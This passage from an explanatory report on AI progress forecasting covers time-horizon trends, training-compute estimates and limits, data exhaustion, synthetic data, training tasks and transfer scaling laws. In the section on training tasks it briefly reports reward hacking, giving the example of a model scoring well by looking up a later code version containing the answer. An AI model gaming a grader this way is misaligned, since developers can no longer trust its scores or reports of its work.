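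Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, but warns that estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. It estimates that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, compared with the 90% speedup in its own index.

An apparent break in a trend can be due to chance, so Epoch AI also tested how well eight curves would have predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, predicted the results of the following months, then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated the process. It did this for the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems.

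On the first three metrics, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models (those trained to work through intermediate steps before answering) and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration. This may be because it allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers have not been training for. But WeirdML has only a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a change in the trend. Several other upward-bending curves did almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but could not say exactly how fast it now was.

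In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* argued that the fast trend came from scaling up reinforcement learning and would probably fade in 2026 or 2027, because a developer can multiply a small reinforcement learning budget many times over, but once that budget takes a sizable share of all compute, it can only grow about as fast as the total. A rough check on Epoch's index shows no slowdown by the autumn of 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, which implies a score of about 167 by October 2026 at 15 points a year, or about 159 at 8 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, close to the faster projection.

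Progress appears to have sped up again on Anthropic's version of the index. METR's November 2026 study found that Anthropic's pace of progress had nearly doubled since October 2025. Globaia notes that METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Forecasters using Epoch's index would extend a steady trend from 2024, rather than the recently steepened trend in Anthropic's.

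### What extrapolation assumes

Extrapolation is attractive because it requires no theory of why AI improves. Sarma and colleagues point to its decent record in neighbouring fields, above all Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They add that several trends can be checked against one another. METR's trend is also unusually regular. An exponential curve explains at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, over a period in which developers greatly changed how they build models.

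Kwa and colleagues tested whether the trend depended on the tasks being tidy. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them just as fast. Among tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the tidier half. This is encouraging, but no task scored above 8 out of 16, and Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

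Agreement between capability trends is weaker evidence than it seems, because the trends are not independent. METR's time horizon and Epoch's index both rely heavily on programming tasks, and both track the same models from the same few companies. If those companies' methods stopped working, both trends would slow.

Growth in time horizons may also slow, because the supply of compute may not keep growing at its past rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms produced 46% of the growth in time horizons (range 31% to 71%) and that growing compute produced the rest. If compute growth halved and algorithmic progress continued unchanged, horizon growth would fall by 27%, and a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 180 days. If compute stopped growing, the doubling time would be about 285 days. Both figures are probably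 too optimistic, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

AI could also steepen the trend by speeding up research. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and the best models were close to that by spring 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether such a speedup explained Anthropic's Mythos, which seemed to represent six months of progress in two. Todd thought AI was helping researchers too little to explain the jump, and that an unusually large training run or a fluke was more likely.

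METR's straight line may reflect ability more than task length. Nguyen and Fithian, who showed that equal multiples of the horizon are not equal gains, also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. Their ability scores, once rescaled, matched METR's plot almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their improved time horizons did. Ability could stay on the line while horizons depart from it if month-long tasks turn out to be much harder or easier for AI than the current conversion implies. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the conversion will stay roughly straight for tasks that long.

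We can't infer the level of capability in other domains from a trend in software. METR found similar time horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. That gap equals five to seven doublings. Even if horizons grow equally fast in both areas, screen-based work would lag software by about two years if horizons double every four months, and by three to four years if they double every seven months.

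### Tasks AI cannot do yet

Extrapolating a trend requires data points, and there are none for tasks at which every model fails. Erdil (2025) raises this objection in an Epoch AI essay, *What AI can currently do is not the story*. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do with some competence, but objects that it works by "anchoring us to past and present capabilities", while most of AI's future economic value should come from tasks it cannot yet do.

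Erdil gives several examples of people making this mistake. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could only do tasks whose rules a programmer could write out, which deep learning soon disproved. Economists later described AI as a "prediction machine", which fitted the systems of the mid-2010s but not the ones that write and program. A 2016 table of what AI could do omitted programming, mathematics, answering questions and the other abilities that seemed most important by 2025.

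Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models can affect 20% of tasks, and automating 23% of those is worth the cost, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Cutting costs on these by 15% raises their productivity by about 17.6%, for a total gain of roughly 0.8%. Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for a technology that is "LLMs, but better". The estimate's weakness is the 20% figure, which rests on the assumption that AI will gain no new kinds of ability in a decade.

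For tasks beyond current AI, Erdil proposes starting from the human brain, which proves that a system with certain resources can do them. The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived about a billion seconds, so learning takes around 10^24 operations. Leading AI developers already use more than that. Since their systems still cannot do everything people can, they must lack a good enough learning algorithm.

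Evolution found an algorithm for human-level intelligence using at most about 10^45 operations. Erdil assumes that developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations in total by 2025, and that the amount they need is equally likely to fall in any tenfold step between that total and 10^45. Starting from 10^30, 15 such steps remain. If total compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of them, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, giving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He argues that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

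The calculation is useful because it gives an answer where a trend line cannot. But the result depends heavily on a guess that the steps should be weighted equally. If the upper limit were 10^40, the same method would give 30% instead of 20%. The method also relies on extrapolation for its thousandfold growth in compute. Erdil's objection is strongest as a warning against treating a slow or absent trend as evidence that AI will not learn to do something. It gives much less reason to doubt a forecast of next year's software horizon.

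### Whether growth should be faster than exponential

With exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, a two-hour horizon would reach a working month in about 20 months, instead of 26 with a constant four-month doubling time. The horizon would become infinite after 40 months, because infinitely many doublings would fit into that time.

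Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do everything human experts can do, at a given success rate, would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite by definition. If anyone builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This does not require explosive growth in ability, because a system with finite ability can have an infinite horizon. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a period in which growth in ability itself steepens as AI speeds up research, followed by a faster but steady exponential once each round of improvement takes the minimum possible time.

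The argument that the trend should steepen soon rests on a common view, reported by Todd, that an AI which can plan and correct its own errors well enough for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. A reader replied that this is plainly untrue of people, because a junior developer who can build a major feature in a few weeks is not necessarily ready to lead a large project for years. This is a good objection to the idea that long tasks need no new skills, but it does not show that each further doubling of task length is as hard as the last, which a steady exponential requires.

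METR still fits an exponential. In the 2025 paper, a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, both fitted poorly. Kwa and colleagues did not use more flexible curves because, with only 12 models, such curves would probably have fitted noise.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the data from the revised tasks: steady exponential growth, two accelerating curves and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The exponential reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and the accelerating curves reach it in November 2027 and January 2028. The exponential reaches a horizon of 125 years in July 2032, and the fastest curve reaches it in December 2029. The curve that levels off almost never reaches either horizon. Thomas Kwa replied that METR has data back to 2019, and that the alternatives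 to the exponential, apart from a slightly accelerating one, would probably fit it less well. Moss refitted all the curves to the longer record and still could not distinguish between them.

Extrapolation is difficult partly because the break in 2024 supports two forecasts. If growth switched once from a slow exponential to a faster one, the doubling time should now stay near four months. If the break was part of a continuous acceleration, the doubling time should keep shrinking. More measurements would distinguish the two, but in spring 2026, just as the forecasts were starting to diverge, the best models passed the range that METR's revised tasks can measure reliably.

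## Tracking and projecting training compute

Time horizons and compute have grown together since 2019, so how soon AI can manage month-long tasks depends partly on how long developers can keep adding compute. Few developers publish the training compute of their best models, so outsiders have to estimate it.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

One method starts from the size of the model. A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, mostly weights. When the network processes a token of training text, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each, so the total is about six:

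training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta published both numbers for the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In many newer models, each token passes through only part of the network, so the formula should include only those active parameters.

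The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, which is below 100% because they spend much of their time waiting for data. For the same Llama model, Meta reported a total of 30.8 million hours of running time on Nvidia H100 chips and a utilisation of about 40%. An H100's peak speed is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying these gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% more than the first method, which is good agreement for this kind of estimate.

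Forecasters have to guess nearly every input for a secret model. The first method also misses the compute used for reinforcement learning unless the forecaster knows how much text the model generated during it. The second method depends on the number format. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so two forecasters who agree about the chips, the dates and the utilisation could still differ by a factor of two if they assume different formats.

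### Training runs and total compute

The final training run can be a small part of a developer's total compute. The rest goes to experiments, training runs that never become products, and serving users (inference). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts the final run at a tenth of research compute in one calculation, based on an Epoch AI analysis of OpenAI's spending in 2024.

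Outsiders can estimate a lab's total compute better than they can estimate how the lab divides it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from OpenAI's own figures for the electrical capacity of its data centres, which were 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Using the power needs of Nvidia's chips and an assumed mix of chip generations, Epoch AI converts these to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches the peak speed of one H100.) These estimates are consistent with the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. If its fleet grew steadily through the year, that works out at around $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, which is a plausible rental price.

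At 40% utilisation, 1.7 million H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 41 hours. No company would stop all its other work to do this, but the calculation shows why fleet size is a poor guide to the size of any one run. An outsider who knows only a developer's total yearly compute cannot tell whether its largest run used 1% of that total or 10%.

How compute is split matters because each use affects a different part of a forecast. Compute for the final run makes that model stronger. Compute for experiments helps researchers find better algorithms, which improve later models too. Compute for inference limits how many people and AI agents can use a model at once.

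Confusing these uses can lead a forecaster to attribute an acceleration to the wrong cause. METR estimated that AI was responsible for 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half.

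Operation counts are also a poor measure of inference, which depends heavily on how fast chips can move data in and out of memory. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6 times while raw compute capacity grew 2.6 times. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so developers may have to choose between serving paying customers and doing research.

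In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. If other developers did the same, forecasters could use published figures instead of guesses.

### How fast training runs have grown

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest runs has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 per year, although it has limited data on closed models released after early 2025. At a factor of 4.5 per year, compute grows about 90-fold in three years.

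The growth comes mainly from developers spending more, chips doing more for each dollar, and runs lasting longer. A 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. Chips become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the training runs of notable models had lengthened by about 20% a year since 2010.

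The cost of a run already includes its length, because developers pay for chips by the hour, so multiplying all three figures would count length twice. The 2.4 for cost splits into 1.2 for longer runs and 2.0 for more spending per day. Multiplying 2.0, 1.2 and 1.3 gives 3.1, well short of 4 to 5. Part of the gap probably comes from the switch to faster number formats, and part from the three figures covering different models and years.

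Longer training runs are the source of compute growth most likely to run out. If a run takes much more than a year, a competitor can start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish first. Once runs stop getting longer, growth has to come from spending and better chips.

### What could limit compute by 2030

To project future compute, a forecaster estimates the largest training run that each necessary input would allow and takes the smallest of these estimates. Investment limits how many chips developers can afford, factory output limits how many exist, and electric power limits how many can run. Construction schedules determine when those chips can start running.

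In the 2024 Epoch AI report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Sevilla and colleagues concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. This is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Reaching it from 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would take growth of about 4.6 times a year, so they expected the historical trend to be just about sustainable.

Power was the tightest physical limit. A network of data centres across the United States might draw 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for training runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. Chip production would allow 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP. The report also considered the supply of training data, which was very uncertain, and delays within each training step. Each step has to pass through the model's layers in order, and the chips have to exchange results before the next step begins, which limits the number of steps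 in a run of a given length. This limit was looser, allowing runs of 3 × 10^30 FLOP or more.

These ranges span factors of 50 to 100, but with training compute growing 4.5 times a year, a factor of 100 is only about three years of growth. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the amount of power available and still be wrong by only a few years about when growth must slow.

The report assessed what was feasible, but not whether anyone would pay for it. In a 2025 Epoch AI essay, Edelman and Ho argued that scaling would slow because larger data centres take longer to plan and build. Investors then have to commit more money further in advance, before seeing what the previous generation of models can earn.

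The data from 2026 show little sign of an immediate shortage. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Individual suppliers can grow much faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents. That quarter's shipments provided more computing power than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

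Some of the chips sold are not yet running, because installation takes time. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of these were operating, or 12 million if it takes two.

Construction has also kept up. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. xAI plans to expand its Colossus 2 site in Tennessee to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. A 100-day training run using the whole site at 40% utilisation would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly fifty times the 10^26 FLOP that the largest runs probably passed in 2025.

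Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop growth at the leading developers. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year.

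Supply becomes a problem later, because the leading developers' compute is growing faster than the world's total. In 2025, OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold and the world's AI compute about threefold, so OpenAI's share rose. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies start with 20% and keep growing at OpenAI's rate while the world's total triples each year, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five.

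Their growth must then slow to the rate at which the world adds computing capacity, unless that rate rises. Sustaining fourfold growth would require investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. Epoch AI suggests this investment could be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and three doublings would take it to $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI has already begun to accelerate the whole economy. Otherwise, it expects growth to slow but not stop, since even constant spending adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

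Developers can also choose to delay training, and projections based on chips and power cannot include such decisions. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

### Kaplan's disclosure

In December 2026, Kaplan provided a rare check on outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute, which Kaplan said have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10^26 operations in training, Kaplan wrote, and many had used considerably less. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

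Vladimir Nesov's comment on backslashN's post gives an example of how such an estimate goes wrong. Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov had inferred a size of 650 billion active parameters from the price of using the models, Anthropic's likely profit margin and the efficiency of its chips, and had assumed 120 training tokens per parameter. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered these figures to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens. The six-operations formula gives 3.0 × 10^26 for the original figures and 7.3 × 10^25 for the revised ones.

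Together, these two modest changes cut the compute estimate to about a quarter. When the number of tokens is a fixed multiple of the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so 31% fewer parameters means about half the compute. Halving the tokens per parameter halves it again. Nesov picked the new values to fit what Anthropic had disclosed, so they don't confirm the disclosure, and nobody outside the company can check them.

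Errors in these estimates damage a forecast more if they change over time. If outsiders had always overestimated training compute by a factor of four, their growth rates would still be right. But if their estimates were accurate in 2024 and four times too high by 2026, compute that seemed to grow 4.5 times a year would really have grown 2.25 times a year. Forecasters usually attribute any improvement that compute does not explain to algorithms, so they would also have underestimated algorithmic progress.

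Forecasts that count models above a threshold are also sensitive to the level. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) predicts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations, a threshold in European law, by the end of 2028. Nesov's correction would not affect that count, because both estimates are above 10^25, but it would remove the Opus models from a count at 10^26.

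The disclosure does not show that the largest runs have stopped growing. Kaplan wrote "most", and Nesov points out that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more compute. Nesov's working figure for the first version of Fable 5 is 3 × 10^26, not far below the 4 to 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI's growth rate implies for 2026.

A low figure for one model may also leave out earlier work. Developers can keep training an existing model, or train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs (distillation), and Nesov suspects Anthropic of doing both. If the figure for a distilled model excludes the larger model's compute, it understates what a company starting from nothing would need.

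Kaplan's prediction is a greater challenge to the whole approach. According to 机器之心, Kaplan predicts that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) attributes rising capabilities to ever larger training runs. If Kaplan is right, that connection has become much weaker.

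Total compute would still matter. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all depend on it. Anthropic probably had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for 10^26 operations in about three days. It chose to keep most of its runs below 10^26 operations. Estimates of its chip fleet and spending are as good as they were before the disclosure, and forecasters should now probably give them more weight than guesses about individual models.

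### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues built their model on total research compute, which makes it less exposed to errors about any one run. It has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. The second equation gives the speed of algorithmic progress. E is the compute available for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

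The important assumption is that only experiments limit algorithmic progress, so research staff, human or AI, do not appear in the second equation. After an adjustment period, which lasts months when compute is growing quickly, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. A slowdown in compute therefore slows the growth of time horizons in two ways, first through smaller training runs and then through slower algorithmic progress.

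Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, which grows at a rate g. They also take F to be a power law, so that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. This gives

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the exponent of the power law. If g halves, so does the growth of time horizons. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* put the loss at only 27%, because it let algorithmic progress continue unchanged.

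The researchers tested the power law by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude (R² = 0.91, or 0.95 after a correction for models trained on an inefficient balance of size and data). The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay the same. The support for the power law is modest. It comes from two model families, and the line flattens somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

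For future compute, the paper uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as the press reported them in September 2025. Projected spending follows the past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. On this path, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives 7 years later than under simple extrapolation.

The stricter milestone is delayed more because more of the progress toward it happens after the slowdown. If growth falls to a third of its former rate after three years, a milestone that was originally four years away still needs one year of progress at the old rate. That now takes three years, so the milestone arrives two years late. A milestone that was originally six years away still needs three years of progress, which now takes nine, so it arrives six years late.

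Whitfill and colleagues also relaxed some assumptions. When they added research staff to the second equation, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Allowing for the flattening in their data lengthened the delays, including the delay to a one-week horizon, which rose from 2 years to 7.

Newer data weaken the result more than either change. The model assumes that the horizon has doubled at a constant rate, about every seven months, but METR's revised estimates put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023. In spring 2026 the best 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours, which is 5.8 doublings short of a month. At 131 days per doubling, it would reach a month in about May 2028, roughly when OpenAI's projected compute starts to slow. If the faster trend holds until then, most of the 7-year delay disappears, though milestones beyond a month would still be delayed.

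Kaplan's disclosure gives reason to question the assumption of constant shares. If training runs stayed the same size while compute for experiments kept growing, the model's equations, with the paper's estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, would predict horizon growth at only about half the usual rate. Progress at Anthropic sped up in 2026, so either its largest runs kept growing or algorithms improved faster than the model predicts.

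The model also rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms quickly enough for progress to accelerate without more hardware. In the model, experiments are the only input to algorithmic progress, so a million automated researchers would contribute nothing without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that their forecasts would hold only until such an explosion began.

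## Training data and transfer learning

More compute improves pretraining only if developers also have enough suitable data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so the optimal number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, and 100 times as much compute requires 10 times as much text. Training compute has grown exponentially, while the web grows roughly linearly, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025). If both trends continue, developers will eventually want more text than people have written.

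### When public text runs out

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted in *Will we run out of data?* that language models would use up high-quality text by 2024. Their 2024 revision of the paper moved the date to about 2028. Text is used up when a single model trains on the whole stock. Later models can still train on it, but developers can no longer improve a model by giving it more of this text.

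The revised estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, so at about 4 bytes per token, the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is junk. From earlier filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers could use 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates. They also assumed that training on the same text several times could be as useful as having up to three to five times as much text. For example, keeping 20% of 510 trillion tokens and multiplying by three gives about 300 trillion, their central estimate (90% interval 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion).

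For demand, they averaged two projections. One extended the past growth of training datasets, about 2.4-fold a year, from the 10 trillion or so tokens in the largest datasets of the time. The other applied the 20-token rule to a forecast of training compute:

tokens = √( (20/6) × training compute )

Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a training run of 5 × 10^28 operations would need about 400 trillion tokens, close to the whole stock of public human-written text. "Will we run out of data?" forecasts that training runs will reach this size in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Many developers "overtrain" their models, using more tokens per parameter than the rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Overtraining by a factor of five would bring the date forward by a year.

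The 2022 forecast was roughly right about demand for training data but underestimated the supply. It put the stock of high-quality text at 10 trillion tokens, assuming that about half of it had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so developers passed the supposed limit when predicted and continued beyond it. By then, researchers had found that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections, which multiplied the estimated stock by five. They had also found that repeating data during training could extend the stock further.

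So far the 2028 date looks reasonable, perhaps slightly early. Epoch AI's growth rate implies a training run of about 4.5 × 10^26 operations in 2026, which would need 39 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. If compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, runs will reach 5 × 10^28 operations during 2029 and need about 400 trillion tokens at the same ratio. At 60 tokens per parameter, Nesov's revised guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, runs would need that many tokens by about the end of 2028. But leading developers rarely publish the size of their datasets, and Epoch AI estimates that language datasets are growing 3.7-fold a year, faster than the forecast assumed. If Kaplan is right that a developer can stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 operations, pretraining may never come close to using the whole stock.

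Good text can become scarce much sooner than text in general. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce the gains from scaling up pretraining. According to the paper, progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good internet text, but reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

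### Repeated and synthetic data

Repeating training data now looks less useful than the 2024 forecast assumed, based on a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. As *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises that study, about four passes worked almost as well as fresh text, worthwhile gains continued to about 16 passes, and gains ended at 40. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the four-pass rule holds only for medium-sized models of about 3 billion parameters, and recommends fewer passes as models grow. In small experiments, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also found that too much repetition raised the loss because the model overfitted, learning details of its training text that don't carry over to new text.

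This probably means the effective stock is smaller for the largest models. Even if repeating data didn't help at all, the stock would fall from 300 trillion tokens to about 100 trillion. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, it would then run out only 15 months earlier.

Developers can also use the extra compute to train a larger model. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) recommends this once further repetition becomes counterproductive. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, making models larger could still improve performance as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited data, and that the gains then level off.

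Synthetic data, generated by AI models, could in principle remove the limit on the quantity of training data. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model trained repeatedly on model outputs can lose information about the original human text, and its own outputs become more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces this problem. Synthetic data works best where a program can reject wrong answers, as in mathematics, programming and games. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought it had reliably improved capabilities only in narrow domains like these. In 2026, Forethought still described it as often less effective than human data.

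### Tasks as training data

Pretraining could draw on documents that people had written for other reasons. Hall (2026) points out in *There is no posttraining data commons* that later training such as reinforcement learning needs tasks instead, and that no comparable public stock of tasks exists, so someone has to make them.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and start-ups about the tasks and environments used to train AI models. A task consists of an instruction and a grader that scores the result. The model attempts the task inside an environment, such as a code repository or a copy of a holiday-rental website. On the rental site, it might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. A task typically costs $200 to $2,000, and a copy of a complex product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1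 billion on environments in a year. At those task prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

Money is not the main constraint. The interviewees' main worry about quality was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up a later version of the code that contains the answer. Tasks also need to be the right difficulty, because a model has nothing to learn from if all its attempts fail or all succeed. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time. One founder said that finding experts to write tasks was easier than managing them and checking their work.

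These tasks help explain how OpenAI's models improved while their pretraining loss barely changed. According to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from training after pretraining.

Developers may have no data at all on some skills, such as operating a particular factory machine. Forethought calls this a limit on coverage, as distinct from limits on quantity and quality. If skills transfer well between kinds of work, developers can leave many gaps in coverage. Otherwise, they have to build training tasks for almost every job.

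### What pretraining is worth

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues measured transfer from one kind of training data to another as an amount of data. They pretrained a model on ordinary text and then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a limited amount of Python code. They also trained models of the same size on Python alone. The effective data transferred is how much more Python a Python-only model would need to match the pretrained model's loss on Python.

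They fitted this equation:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data (both in characters), and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode vocabulary and word positions. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python:

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

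By the fitted equation, pretraining is worth about 475 times as much Python as the model saw in fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues read a multiple of about 1,000 off their graph for this case, so the equation is only approximate. Pretraining helps most when task data are scarce. With ten times as much Python for fine-tuning, the amount of data that pretraining is worth rises by half, to 215 million characters, but that is only 72 times the fine-tuning data.

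Transferred data grows faster with model size than with the amount of fine-tuning data. Making a model ten times larger gives 2.4 times as much transferred data, about the same increase as from using a hundred times as much fine-tuning data. When Hernandez and colleagues kept the amount of Python small and fixed, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained models kept improving.

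The source of the pretraining data also matters. When half of it was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. In the same example, D_T rises to 546 million characters, nearly four times the amount from text alone. Hernandez and colleagues interpret a smaller α as a sign that the two kinds of data are closer. The relation is directional, so transfer from text to Python need not equal transfer from Python to text.

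The equation holds only when task data are scarce, meaning at most a tenth of what a model would need to get within about 1% of its best possible loss. When Python data were plentiful, small pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues tested transfer only to Python and did not test reinforcement learning.

### The gap that pretraining cannot close

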